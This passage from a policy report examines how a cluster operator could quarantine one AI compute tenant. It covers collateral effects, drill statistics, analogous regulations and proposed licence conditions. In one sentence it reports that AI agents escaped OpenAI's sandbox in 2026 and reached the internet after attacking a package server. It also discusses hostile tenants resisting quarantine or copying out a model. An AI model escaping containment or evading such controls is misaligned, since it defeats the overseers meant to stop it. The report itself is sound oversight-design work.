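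A quarantine can put extra load on shared storage. Tenants that receive a warning may all save checkpoints at once, and machines that lose access to storage may all try to reconnect when it returns.

The first surge of checkpoint writes should be short. At 16 bytes per parameter, a complete checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.1 terabytes. If storage can write 50 gigabytes per second, saving it takes about 22 seconds. Five tenants saving checkpoints of that size together would need almost two minutes, and a sixth tenant reading training data might have to wait.

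The operator can avoid most of this by warning only the tenants whose servers it may switch off. In the example cluster, that means C and the customers on the MIG server. If it has to warn more tenants, it can give each a different time to save, or limit how much of the storage system's capacity each can use.

The Cloudflare outage gives one measurement of the second surge. When R2 returned, customers' software reconnected at once and overloaded the part of the system that keeps track of stored files. In North America, the error rate in the database behind it rose by only 0.09 percent for 23 minutes. A training cluster may behave differently, because hundreds of machines can request the same large checkpoint simultaneously.

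Surges like these follow an outage of the whole storage system. Disconnecting only B removes load, but B's machines may keep sending requests that the storage system has to reject. Blocking B's network route as well stops those requests from reaching the storage system.

### Sudden drops in electrical load

The processors in a training job work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for server racks, reports that an H100's power use can drop by 80 percent almost instantly when the chips pause to exchange data. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) lists other causes of these swings, including jobs starting, ending or failing.

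Other tenants could suffer because they share electrical equipment with the quarantined workload. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes how a synchronised change in power use passes from the racks to the building's distribution units, its substation and its connection to the grid. If the change disrupted any of these, every tenant supplied through that equipment could lose power.

This is very unlikely in the example cluster. B's 32 ordinary servers use up to about 320 kilowatts. The 100-megawatt cluster paper budgets about 50 kilowatts for a rack of 36 GB200 GPUs, which is how many B has in its half rack. Stopping B would therefore reduce the load by about 370 kilowatts, and the building already handles swings almost that large whenever B's GPUs pause to exchange data.

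Much larger drops in demand do put the grid at risk. Energy Central reports that dozens of data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid at once in 2024, removing 1.5 gigawatts of demand, about 4,000 times as much as B uses. Cuthrell (2026) compares losing more than a gigawatt of computing load to the sudden failure of a large power station. These events involved whole data centres, and none of these accounts describes an operator stopping a single tenant.

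The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has begun to treat such drops as a planning problem. Its *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) warns that they can happen within seconds and leave grid operators little or no time to respond. *Essential Action to Industry* (May 2026) asked grid planners to study reductions that customers cause themselves and to find out how fast each computing site could cut its demand. These actions aren't mandatory.

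NERC is also preparing to register computing sites that use 20 megawatts or more. A tenant would need roughly 16,000 H100s to use that much, at about 1.25 kilowatts per GPU, including the rest of the server. An operator with a tenant this large should include the tenant's sudden shutdown in the figures it gives the grid company.

#### How operators smooth the drop

Some operators fill the pauses in training with useless calculations to keep power use steady. The 100-megawatt cluster paper describes software that does this, which can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3 percent. But it runs on the same GPUs as the training job, so it stops when the operator cuts their power. Equipment in the rack's power supply could help more. The *EasyRider* prototype spreads an 80 percent drop in power draw over tens of seconds.

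The operator can also switch servers off in groups. A tenant with 100,000 H100s would use about 125 megawatts, and stopping its servers evenly over 10 minutes would reduce demand by 12.5 megawatts a minute. The tenant would get an average of five more minutes on each GPU, or about 8,300 GPU-hours in total. If the operator had already cut its network connections, the tenant couldn't send out the results, and a job spread over many servers would already have stalled.

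Restarting B also needs care. If the operator let other tenants use B's share of the power during the hold, switching B's servers back on could overload a panel that supplies several racks. According to the same cluster paper, one type of panel can tolerate a 10 percent overload for 17 minutes but trips after 60 seconds at 40 percent. If the panel tripped, the other tenants on it would lose power, even if the quarantine itself had gone smoothly.

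### People who use the tenant's service

A quarantine with zero collateral loss can still harm thousands of people. Suppose B's four-GPU virtual machine runs a chatbot that answers 20 requests a second. Stopping the machine takes no GPUs from any other tenant, but 72,000 requests an hour go unanswered. The operator needs to estimate this harm separately, because GPU-hours don't measure it.

The number of GPUs can be a misleading measure of how many people a quarantine affects. B's 256-GPU training run may have no outside users, while its virtual machine serves customers all day. The people affected may also include customers of B's customers, whom the operator has never heard of, as happened when Railway was suspended.

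An outage in Azure's Swedish data centres on 29 September 2026 gives some idea of what such users experience. For almost six hours, customers of Microsoft's AI services there had slow responses and failed requests. Microsoft's review doesn't estimate how many people this affected or what it cost them. The failures were intermittent, and some customers' requests could go to other regions. If an operator stopped everything B runs, all requests from B's users would fail unless B also rented from another provider.

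The same outage suggests how B's service could fail again after its release. The outage began when a software update cleared cached account information, which sent about 20 times the normal traffic to one internal service. Servers there failed their health checks and restarted repeatedly, and retries added to the load. B's service would also restart with nearly empty caches while waiting users tried to reconnect, so B should let them back in gradually.

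An operator can ask tenants in advance whether they supply hospitals, emergency services or other customers who couldn't tolerate a sudden stop. It would then know whom to call during a quarantine, even if it couldn't tell them why the service had stopped. It could also require tenants with such customers to keep a backup with another provider.

### Immediate or staged cut-off

An immediate cut-off makes sense if B could do the damage before a notice period ended, for example by copying a model out of the cluster. Notice would also give a hostile tenant a reason to act faster.

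A staged cut-off suits harm that builds up slowly, such as a long training run or a service that will need an export licence in 90 days. If B's training is the problem but its chatbot is harmless, the operator could stop the 32 servers and the half rack immediately and give the virtual machine's users a day to move. B could then use only 96 GPU-hours, compared with about 7,100 if the operator delayed the whole quarantine by a day.

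This works only if the operator can be confident about what each machine does. B could move other work onto the virtual machine during the extra day, so the operator should block that machine's access to the training checkpoints and stop B from resizing it. If an intruder has taken over B's account, the operator can't trust the chatbot either and should stop everything.

Separate subscriptions let Microsoft suspend only some of the services it provided to Israel's defence ministry. If a tenant runs its public service and its training under one account, with the same keys and storage, the operator has much less choice about what to suspend.

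## Whether a regulator could rely on it

Suppose a regulator orders the quarantine of tenant B, and an hour later the operator replies that it has succeeded. The operator may have stopped all 296 of B's whole GPUs but crashed tenant C's job, or left C's job running but overlooked B's second account. Unless the regulator decided beforehand what counts as success, it has no basis for accepting or rejecting the reply.

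### What to measure

An operator can do well on some of the questions below and badly on others.

| Question | What to measure | How the example operator could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Did it select the right tenant? | Accounts and machines missed or wrongly included | It overlooks B's second account, and 64 GPUs keep running |
| Did everything stop? | Share of the tenant's hardware that power and network readings show is off | The control plane lists 41 machines as stopped, but one still draws full power |
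| How fast? | Time from receiving the order to stopping the last machine | Forty machines stop in five minutes and the last takes two hours |
| Did it stay stopped? | Any computing the tenant does before its authorised release | Automatic repair software restarts a server overnight |
| What did others lose? | GPU-hours lost and jobs interrupted | It cuts power to the shared server, and C loses 40 GPU-hours |
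| Who can verify it? | Evidence that someone other than the operator can collect | The only record is the operator's own status page |

Timing should start when the operator receives the order, because finding the right accounts and getting approval may take longer than running the commands. An average stopping time isn't much use, since it wouldn't show if one server kept running for two hours.

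Independent verification matters most, because without it the operator supplies all the evidence about its own performance. Heim and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that new American and European AI rules lacked practical ways to catch violations, such as random inspections.

An inspector could check a quarantine by renting servers under a company name the operator doesn't recognise and running a program on them that writes the time to disk every second. The regulator would then order that company's quarantine. Once the quarantine was lifted, each server's log would show when it stopped and whether it restarted early. The inspector could also open a second account under another name to test whether the operator finds servers a customer has hidden, and run a separate test tenant on the same hardware to measure losses to other customers.

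Using a test tenant would also avoid the constitutional problem Lu raises about searching customers' data, because inspectors would read only their own files. But a test tenant with a few servers can't show how the operator would handle a customer that occupies half the building.

### What a record of successful drills proves

A drill succeeds or fails as a whole, so the regulator has to combine its criteria into one test, such as "every machine off within 15 minutes and no other tenant's job interrupted".

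Let p be the chance that a quarantine fails when needed, which is its probability of failure on demand. If the operator runs n independent drills, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

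| Drills without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on p | Time needed at two drills a year | Time needed at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent | 5 years | 10 weeks |
| 30 | About 10 percent | 15 years | 7 months |
| 300 | About 1 percent | 150 years | Almost 6 years |
| 3,000 | About 0.1 percent | 1,500 years | 58 years |

The regulator can rule out failure rates above the bound with reasonable confidence, but the true rate may be much lower. A procedure with a 2 percent failure rate would pass 30 drills in a row more than half the time, while one with a 10 percent failure rate would do so only about 4 percent of the time.

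A single failure in 30 drills raises the upper bound from about 10 percent to 15, and the operator would need 16 more drills without a failure to bring it back down to 10. The operator will probably want to fix the cause and leave the failed drill out of the count. But the earlier successes tested the procedure as it was before the fix, so a strict regulator would start counting again from zero.

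Other industries use figures like these. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades rarely used safety functions by their probability of failure on demand. The lowest grade covers probabilities of 1 to 10 percent, and the next covers 0.1 to 1 percent. Thirty clean drills would only just support the lowest grade. Certification also requires evidence about how engineers designed the system.

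Frequent drills are affordable. If each one left 296 GPUs idle for two hours, 300 drills over six years would cost about $355,000 at two dollars per GPU-hour, or about 0.3 percent of what the example cluster could earn in that time. Finding 296 free GPUs every week would be harder, so most drills would have to be smaller.

Operators can also gather evidence at no extra cost, because they already disconnect servers that customers return. If an operator had checked 3,000 such removals and found no failures, it could claim a failure rate below about 0.1 percent for that step. That rate would apply only to unhurried removals where the departing customer has no reason to resist.

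#### Seven steps at 99 percent

A quarantine in the example cluster has seven steps. The first is finding what B runs, and the other six go from blocking new machines to holding the result. If each step works 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, all seven work about 93 percent of the time (0.99^7), so the quarantine would fail about once in 15 attempts. For the whole procedure to work 99 percent of the time, each step could fail only about once in 700 attempts.

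If the operator has switched off every server but fails to revoke a credential, B may still reach its stored data but can't compute. The 93 percent figure is therefore pessimistic for an order that concerns only the computation.

Testing the steps separately misses mistakes in passing work from one step to the next. For example, the quarantine would fail if the software that sends power commands read an old copy of the inventory, even if the current inventory were perfect and every command worked. An operator might still prefer separate tests because it can test a power command on a spare server at any time.

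### Shared causes and a resisting tenant

The drill calculation assumes that drills are independent and resemble real emergencies. Three hundred drills on the same four servers, with the same script and the same engineer, mostly repeat one test. If the asset register lists the wrong address for a server elsewhere in the building, repeating these drills will not reveal it.

Real quarantine orders may also arrive when a quarantine is more likely to fail. Suppose it fails 1 percent of the time in ordinary conditions and half the time when someone is attacking the control plane. If one real order in ten arrives during such an attack, the overall failure rate is about 6 percent. The operator could run 300 drills in ordinary conditions, see few or no failures, and never discover that higher rate.

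The operator can run some drills with the control plane switched off, or at night without the usual staff, but it has to count these separately. If only three of 30 successful drills took place without the control plane, the upper bound on the failure rate for that condition is 63 percent.

If each of the seven steps works 99 percent of the time, the chance that at least one fails can't exceed 7 percent, even if the failures share a cause. But a single fault can make several steps much less reliable at once, and disable the fallbacks too. Two stopping methods that each work 99 percent of the time would both fail once in 10,000 attempts if their failures were independent. That rises to about once in 900 if one attempt in 1,000 coincides with a fault that blocks both, such as the loss of the system that stores their passwords.

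A hostile tenant causes a deeper problem because its resistance isn't random. If B knows a flaw that always lets it keep a program running, the quarantine will fail against B every time, even if the operator has a perfect record against test tenants that never resisted. The operator's drills can also teach B what to expect.

Regulators can hire testers to act as a hostile tenant, with administrator rights on rented servers and instructions to keep something running. If the testers fail, that is useful evidence only about attackers with similar skill and patience. The AI agents that escaped OpenAI's sandbox in 2026 reached the internet 18 days after their first attack on the package server, so a two-day test of that sandbox might have found nothing.

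This weakens the case for isolation far more than the case for a halt, because B has to prevent a halt in the minutes before the power goes off.

### Four standards that regulators already use

US authorities have rules about separating cloud customers, singling out one telephone subscriber and blocking one trader's orders. The private body that sets payment-card standards also has rules on separation. The provisions below rely on tests, reviews and signed statements, and none sets a maximum failure rate.

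#### Military cloud rules

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets security requirements for cloud companies that hold US military data. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) sorts that data into impact levels. At level 4, military and commercial customers may share hardware if the provider gives evidence of strong virtual separation through encryption or access controls. The provider must also monitor for attempts to cross the boundary.

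At level 5, which includes unclassified national security systems, the rules require physical separation from customers outside the federal government but only virtual separation between federal customers. The document isn't entirely consistent. Another passage allows logical separation from non-military infrastructure at level 5, and DISA notes that the section is under review. Level 6, for data classified up to Secret, requires dedicated infrastructure.

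Providers need a yearly assessment by an independent or approved government assessor, and monthly vulnerability scans, to keep their authorisation at level 4 or above. For cloud systems that manage encryption keys, the National Security Agency prefers to test the platform directly and accepts the vendor's word only where testing isn't feasible. It records which method it used for each requirement. A regulator could likewise mark each claim in the quarantine evidence as tested or merely stated.

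The duty in these rules that comes close to a quarantine is that the provider must be able, on request or under a subpoena, to isolate a single government customer's data so that investigators can examine it without the provider's involvement. But this duty covers stored data, and the customer is a government office that isn't trying to escape. The military is also protecting its own work from other customers, and it can switch providers if the evidence is poor. A regulator quarantining B has to contain a customer that chose the provider and may prefer weak controls.

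#### Payment-card rules

Companies that handle card payments must meet the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), written by the PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies founded. After 31 March 2025, it became mandatory for cloud providers with several customers on shared systems to run penetration tests at least every six months to confirm that the separation between those customers works. The standard suggests building mock customer environments and trying to get from one into another, or into one from the internet. An assessor then examines the latest results.

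The stated reason for the tests is that a provider's own technical changes could accidentally open a hole between customers. A related requirement, reproduced in WithPCI's *11.4.6 Additional requirement for service providers*, is that service providers also test after any change to the controls that separate card data from other networks, and cover every separation method in use. For an AI cluster, a similar rule would mean testing Ethernet, InfiniBand, NVLink and storage separately. The PCI Security Standards Council has already tightened the schedule once. Service providers had to test these controls only once a year until February 2018, according to the council's *How does PCI DSS Requirement impact timing of penetration tests*.

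According to myctrl.tools, a site that reproduces the standard's text, a multi-tenant provider must either show customers evidence of penetration tests on the infrastructure they rent or promptly let them run their own tests. Tenant C could use such a right to check its separation from tenant B before an emergency.

The standard excludes companies that provide only shared data-centre services such as space, equipment and bandwidth. If the same definition applied to AI clusters, it would probably cover a neocloud whose tenants share networks and storage, but it would not cover YTL if YTL is only a landlord, as it says.

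A penetration test looks for holes in a permanent boundary, whereas a quarantine creates a new boundary on command, around a tenant that until then had legitimate access to its storage and the internet. An operator could pass every separation test and still take a day to work out which machines belong to the tenant. Two tests a year also can't establish a low failure rate on their own, since 30 tests would take 15 years.

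#### Isolating one telephone subscriber

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires telephone carriers to build in the ability to single out one customer's communications. The U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements* describes this as "expeditiously isolating" them so that the government can intercept them under a court order or other lawful authorisation. The carrier must do so with minimal interference to any subscriber's service and protect the privacy of communications the government isn't authorised to intercept.

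The law doesn't let agencies dictate the design of a carrier's equipment. Carriers can meet the requirement by following published industry standards, so they prove compliance largely by showing that their equipment conforms. The same approach might suit AI clusters, since a rule that specified InfiniBand partition keys would be useless on an Ethernet fabric.

CALEA also deals with how many orders a carrier can handle at once. The Attorney General had to publish the number of simultaneous interceptions that agencies might need, and carriers had 180 days to identify systems that lacked the capacity. The government could agree to pay for upgrades. A cloud regulator would need a similar figure, because stopping one tenant in 15 minutes doesn't show that an operator could stop 20 subsidiaries of the same company at once.

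The comparison with CALEA fails on the most important point, because the law requires carriers to let the government intercept calls, not to cut them off. The call continues while the government listens, and the customer isn't supposed to notice. If a carrier misses a call, investigators lose some evidence, but if a quarantine misses a server, the customer's workload keeps running on it. The law also exempts information services and usually doesn't require a carrier to decrypt what a customer has encrypted.

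In November 2024, US agencies said that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies, which must comply with CALEA, and copied some information that was subject to law-enforcement requests. A quarantine tool that can stop any tenant within minutes would attract intruders too. The operator should require two people to approve each use, and should keep a log that neither of them can alter.

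#### Brokers' control over customers' orders

Some brokers give customers direct electronic access to stock exchanges. Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires these brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that exceed a customer's credit limit, that look like errors or that the customer isn't allowed to place. The broker must review the controls at least once a year and keep a record of the review, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

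The most useful part for AI clusters is the requirement that a broker keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". The broker can delegate some of them by contract, but only to a customer that is a registered broker or dealer and is better placed to apply them. The original broker remains responsible. An equivalent rule would prevent a cloud operator from handing control of its power controls and switches to a bare-metal tenant by contract, but the tenant could still keep the operator out of the tenant's operating systems.

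Brokers can use other companies' software for these controls. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* explains that they must keep exclusive control of it and do their own checks instead of relying on the vendor's claims. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists cases where firms failed to understand how vendors' controls worked or let a trading venue set the limits. A neocloud that has installed NVIDIA's management software but never tested its isolation commands would be in a similar position.

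A signed certificate does not guarantee that controls will work. In August 2012, about a year after most of the rule took effect, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the company more than $460 million. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million for failings in its controls.

The broker's task is also simpler than a cloud operator's. Every order must pass a check before it reaches the exchange, and an order that the broker rejects never takes effect. B's training run passed the operator's check when B rented the servers, perhaps months ago, and now continues without needing further approval.

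### The case for relying on a quarantine

The main argument for a single-tenant quarantine is that shutting down the whole cluster harms many more people. In a one-day shutdown of the example cluster, the other tenants would lose about 19,200 GPU-hours, even if none of them lost any saved work. If the operator quarantined one tenant and had to cut power to the shared server, C would lose about 40. A regulator could therefore reasonably use the quarantine on much weaker evidence, and so use it earlier. If it could only shut down the building, it would probably wait until it was nearly certain, and the training run might have finished by then.

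The operator can also reverse a well-run quarantine within hours if the suspicion was wrong, as long as it has kept the tenant's disks and settings.

Governments already rely on private companies to restrict particular customers. Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to banks, which must act to prevent illicit payments, and to airlines, which must refuse boarding to certain passengers. In both cases the company serves everyone else as usual. The comparison is more helpful on legal authority than on technique, because an airline stops a passenger before boarding, while a cloud provider would have to isolate a workload that is already running.

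Quarantine is also easier where it matters most, because the largest AI developers tend to rent whole servers, which the operator can switch off without affecting other customers' servers.

### The case against

A regulator would have little evidence to rely on, since no operator seems to have published a trial of quarantine on a large customer. Microsoft's suspension of services for Israel's defence ministry shows that a company can disable part of one customer's account, but Microsoft didn't have to act faster than a hostile program. The missing keys and weak storage permissions that Nanos and colleagues found in their 2026 tests suggest that some operators' boundaries between customers don't work even under ordinary conditions.

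A quarantine also depends on the operator's cooperation. B provides more than a quarter of the example cluster's rent, so the operator has a reason to work slowly or to accept B's explanation. This conflict of interest is worse if the operator and the AI developer are the same company or close partners. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer shouldn't be able to avoid oversight by describing its computing as internal use. But when the use is internal, the staff cutting the power would work for the company whose project they were stopping, so a regulator would need its own people on site.

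A determined customer may move its work elsewhere. Heim and colleagues warn that strict rules in a few countries could push AI work to places with weaker ones. B could also keep checkpoints with a second provider and resume there, even if the quarantine worked perfectly.

Quarantine is also open to a political objection, because if stopping one company harms nobody else, few people will complain when a government does it for a bad reason. Requiring lawful authorisation, as CALEA does, would partly address this. A regulator could be allowed to order a quarantine immediately but need a court's approval to continue it beyond a few days.

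#### Using a whole-cluster shutdown as the fallback

Many of these objections are less serious if the regulator can still shut down the whole cluster. It could order a quarantine with a deadline, then order a full shutdown if nobody has confirmed by the deadline that B has stopped. Suppose the quarantine fails one time in ten and a full shutdown lasts a day. The other tenants would lose an average of about 1,900 GPU-hours per order from full shutdowns, compared with 19,200 if the regulator always shut down the cluster.

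A quarantine that works only 90 percent of the time is worth having when there is time for a second attempt, as with a training run that needs another month to finish. Thirty drills without a failure might be enough evidence for such a case, at least if they resembled the real event.

If B is copying a model out of the cluster, a failed attempt to isolate it does much more harm. Over a fast enough internet link, one server could send out about 22 terabytes in 15 minutes. The regulator could require the operator to cut the entire site's internet connection first, then restore it for the other tenants once B is isolated. Their training jobs could mostly continue, though any public services they ran would go offline for a while.

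The fallback, a full shutdown of the cluster, needs its own evidence. An operator can't shut down a full cluster every week for practice, and two successful tests would leave an upper bound of 78 percent on the failure rate. Confidence has to come mainly from the shutdown's simplicity, because staff can see whether the switches are open and the machines have lost power. They still need to know about every power supply, because cutting the grid connection would start the batteries and backup generators meant to keep the servers running.

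The fallback also depends on the operator's cooperation, since management that is unwilling to stop B may be equally unwilling to stop everyone. If it is, the regulator would need legal authority to enter the building and staff who know which switches to open.

### Illustrative licence conditions

A government that licensed large AI clusters could make a tested quarantine a condition of the licence. No regulator has adopted the example conditions below, and their time limits are assumptions that trials would need to check.

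| Level of sharing | Time limit | Regular drills | If the operator misses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant in a building or cluster | All servers off within 30 minutes | A full stop before each new tenant moves in, and weekly tests on spare servers | Cut power to the building's computing equipment |
| Whole servers on shared networks | Internet and storage access cut within 5 minutes, servers off within 15 | Weekly, with a test tenant | Cut the servers' power at the rack |
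| One server divided between tenants | The tenant's virtual machine off within 15 minutes, with no loss to neighbours | Weekly, with test tenants on both parts of a server | Give neighbours five minutes to save their work, then cut the server's power |
| One accelerator divided between tenants | The tenant's programs ended within 15 minutes, with no loss to neighbours | Weekly, with test tenants on the same chip | Move the neighbours elsewhere, then switch off the server within an hour |

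B's half of the NVL72 rack would fall in the second row, because B has whole trays there. The operator should count drills separately at each level, since successful drills on bare-metal servers are weak evidence that drills on MIG instances would succeed.

These limits would apply to urgent orders. If the concern is a slow training run, the regulator could allow a day so that neighbouring customers can prepare. In either case, the operator should move to the fallback automatically when the time runs out. Otherwise its staff may spend hours retrying a failed command to avoid interrupting other customers.

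Independent testers should run a larger exercise every six months and after any major change to the network or control software, following the payment-card schedule. They should choose the date and the target themselves. Each year, at least one exercise should take place with the control plane unavailable and another with testers trying to resist the quarantine. The regulator should choose the testers even if the operator pays them, because an operator would have a reason to choose lenient ones.

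The records should let someone else repeat the test. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required this of developers' safety tests, according to the text in AGORA. It would also have required a senior officer to sign an annual statement describing the testing it relied on. An operator's records could include the order, the inventory, every command and reply, power readings before and after, and the losses that other tenants reported. The power readings measure the operator's equipment, so the operator could share them without revealing its customers' files.

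Operators should have to report failed drills as well as successful ones, since the calculation is meaningless if failures are left out. A 72-hour deadline would match the one in SB 1047 for developers to report safety incidents. The full reports should probably stay confidential until the operator has fixed the flaws, because a list of servers that wouldn't switch off would help an attacker.

The licence should also require the operator to keep direct control of the BMCs, switches and power supply, whatever its contracts say. And it should state how many tenants the operator must be able to stop at once.

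A new operator would have no drill record. The regulator could still license it, but limit how much computing it rents to any one tenant until it has completed 30 drills without a failure, which would take about seven months. If a later drill failed, the regulator could reimpose the limit until the operator had fixed the cause and built up a new record.
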